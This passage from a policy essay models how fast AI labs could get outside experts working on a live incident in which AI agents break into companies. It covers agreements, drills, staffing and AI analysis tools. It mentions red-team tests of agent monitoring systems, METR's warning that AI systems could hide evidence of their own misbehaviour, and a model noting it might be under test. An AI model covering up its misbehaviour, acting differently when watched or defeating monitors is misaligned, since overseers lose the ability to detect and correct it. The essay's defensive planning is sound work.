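Without the agreement, an executive wants to give the lab's own team the day to fix the problem, so nobody looks for help until 4 p.m. on Saturday. It takes five hours to reach someone at an outside organisation who can commit staff over a weekend. The two sides' lawyers then argue until Sunday afternoon about confidentiality, liability, payment and publication. Vetting runs until 9 p.m., and the accounts are ready at 3 a.m. on Monday.

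The staff gathering the records have never done it before, and they find customers' files mixed in with the agents' activity, so the job takes them until noon. The helpers begin at 2 p.m. on Monday, 60 hours after the alarm. By the end of the third day they have done 12 of the 20 hours of work needed, and they finish at hour 80.

If the agents break into one more company every seven hours, they reach four companies before the helpers finish if the agreement is in place, and eleven if it is not. The agreement saves 47 hours in all. Of these, 15 come from legal review, 10 from deciding earlier to ask for help, and the other 22 from finding and vetting helpers, opening accounts and gathering records. Briefing the helpers takes the same time either way.

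A well-run lab without an agreement would vet the helpers and prepare their accounts while the lawyers talked. This would save 14 hours, and the helpers would finish at hour 66, after nine break-ins. If a lab with an agreement ignored the trigger and waited until hour 14 to call, its helpers would still finish at hour 43, after six break-ins. Most of the benefit therefore comes from doing the paperwork early, so a lab has good reason to sign even if it doubts its executives would obey a trigger.

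The assumed delays are not obviously too long. METR's researchers started work at OpenAI ten days after the alert of 19 July, and Anthropic was still planning a METR review a month after announcing the talks. Both inquiries concerned attacks that had already ended, so the people involved had less reason to hurry. Lawyers can also work much faster when somebody is in danger. No lab has published how long it would take to bring a helper into a live incident, though a lab could find out by holding a drill.

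### Exercises

Curi reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through worst-case scenarios, and that the effort focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

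Briefing Congress has some value because lawmakers may have to give an agency new powers quickly. It also helps the companies, which want to shape the rules that would follow a disaster. But a lab won't learn from it whether an outside expert could log in to its systems on a Saturday night.

OpenAI told Curi that it holds preparedness exercises in which "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". Anthropic declined to comment. Through discussion, teams can discover that two managers each expected the other to call for help, but they are less likely to discover that the helper's password has expired. Security staff at either company may run more practical drills that they don't discuss with journalists.

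Tests of monitoring systems are closer to a realistic drill. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. METR reported a similar test at OpenAI seven months later. Both tests were meant to check whether an alarm would go off. A lab could extend them by having the tester set off an alarm without warning the duty staff, then timing each step until an outside helper reads the first record.

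Such a drill should include the helper's staff and sometimes take place on a weekend. Running it twice a year would be enough to keep the contact list and accounts current. Each drill would take only a day, with perhaps a few dozen people involved. A lab that could not get a helper working within a day during a drill would have little reason to expect better in a real emergency.

### Are there enough experts?

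The 72-hour example assumes that three experts are free on a Saturday morning. To keep three on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts, a lab would need nine people. If three labs had emergencies in the same week, perhaps because their models shared a flaw, they would need 27. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI total twelve people, and both teams already have full-time work. METR also has two assessments planned at OpenAI and a separate eight-week inquiry into Anthropic's incidents, so it would be an obvious first choice for both labs.

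Money is not METR's main constraint. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate AI incidents. But METR has not said in its published updates how many people it has hired with this money, and the money does not in itself give it access to a lab's logs. An emergency would strain evaluators' resources and access, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little of either.

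Training new people is also difficult when experts have not agreed on methods. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote in a personal capacity. She pointed out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A forensic firm can teach recruits an established procedure, but an expert on misbehaving models has to rely more on experience, which few people outside the labs have.

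Outside experts also need more than general skill with AI. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they examine, EconoTimes reported. An AI agent combines a model with other software, so someone who tests only the model can miss what the other software does. Experts embedded at one lab will know its software well but may need a day or two to understand another's.

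Labs can also reduce the number of outside experts by hiring them or buying the organisations they work for. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz relayed. If the deal had gone ahead, a rival lab would have been far less willing to ask Goodfire for help during an emergency.

Several labs could share a reserve of 40 or 50 outside people, including university researchers and former lab employees. The labs could vet them in advance and pay their employers to release them for a week when needed. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding. Governments could also pay for spare staff, because an evaluator whose staff are all fully booked cannot respond to an emergency without abandoning other work. The reserve would still be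 too small if every leading lab were in trouble at once, so somebody would have to decide which lab got help first. A government agency would be better placed to make that decision than the labs, which would each put themselves first.

### How far can AI tools fill the gap?

AI tools can already do much of the reading, as they did for Hugging Face and for the METR and Redwood researchers. Three experts using them might cover as much material as a much larger team. The tools could also separate customers' files from the records a helper needs, a task that took nine hours in the example without an agreement.

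Faster analysis does not, however, shorten the time needed for permission and preparation. Suppose AI tools halve the helpers' 20 hours of work. With the agreement, they finish at hour 23. Without it, they finish at hour 70, because permission and preparation take 60 hours. A lab with excellent tools but no agreement would still finish much later than one with ordinary tools and an agreement.

A lab also has to be able to trust the tools it uses to investigate an incident. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so labs should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. Using another developer's model to read the records is safer than using the model that caused the incident, though two models trained in similar ways could miss the same things.

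Good results on safety tests offer only limited reassurance. Apollo Research found that the model Argon misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but its outputs also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident in the improvement. A lab could learn more by giving its chosen model the records of an old incident that experts have already analyzed, then checking what the model misses. People should also check a sample of the model's work during a real emergency.
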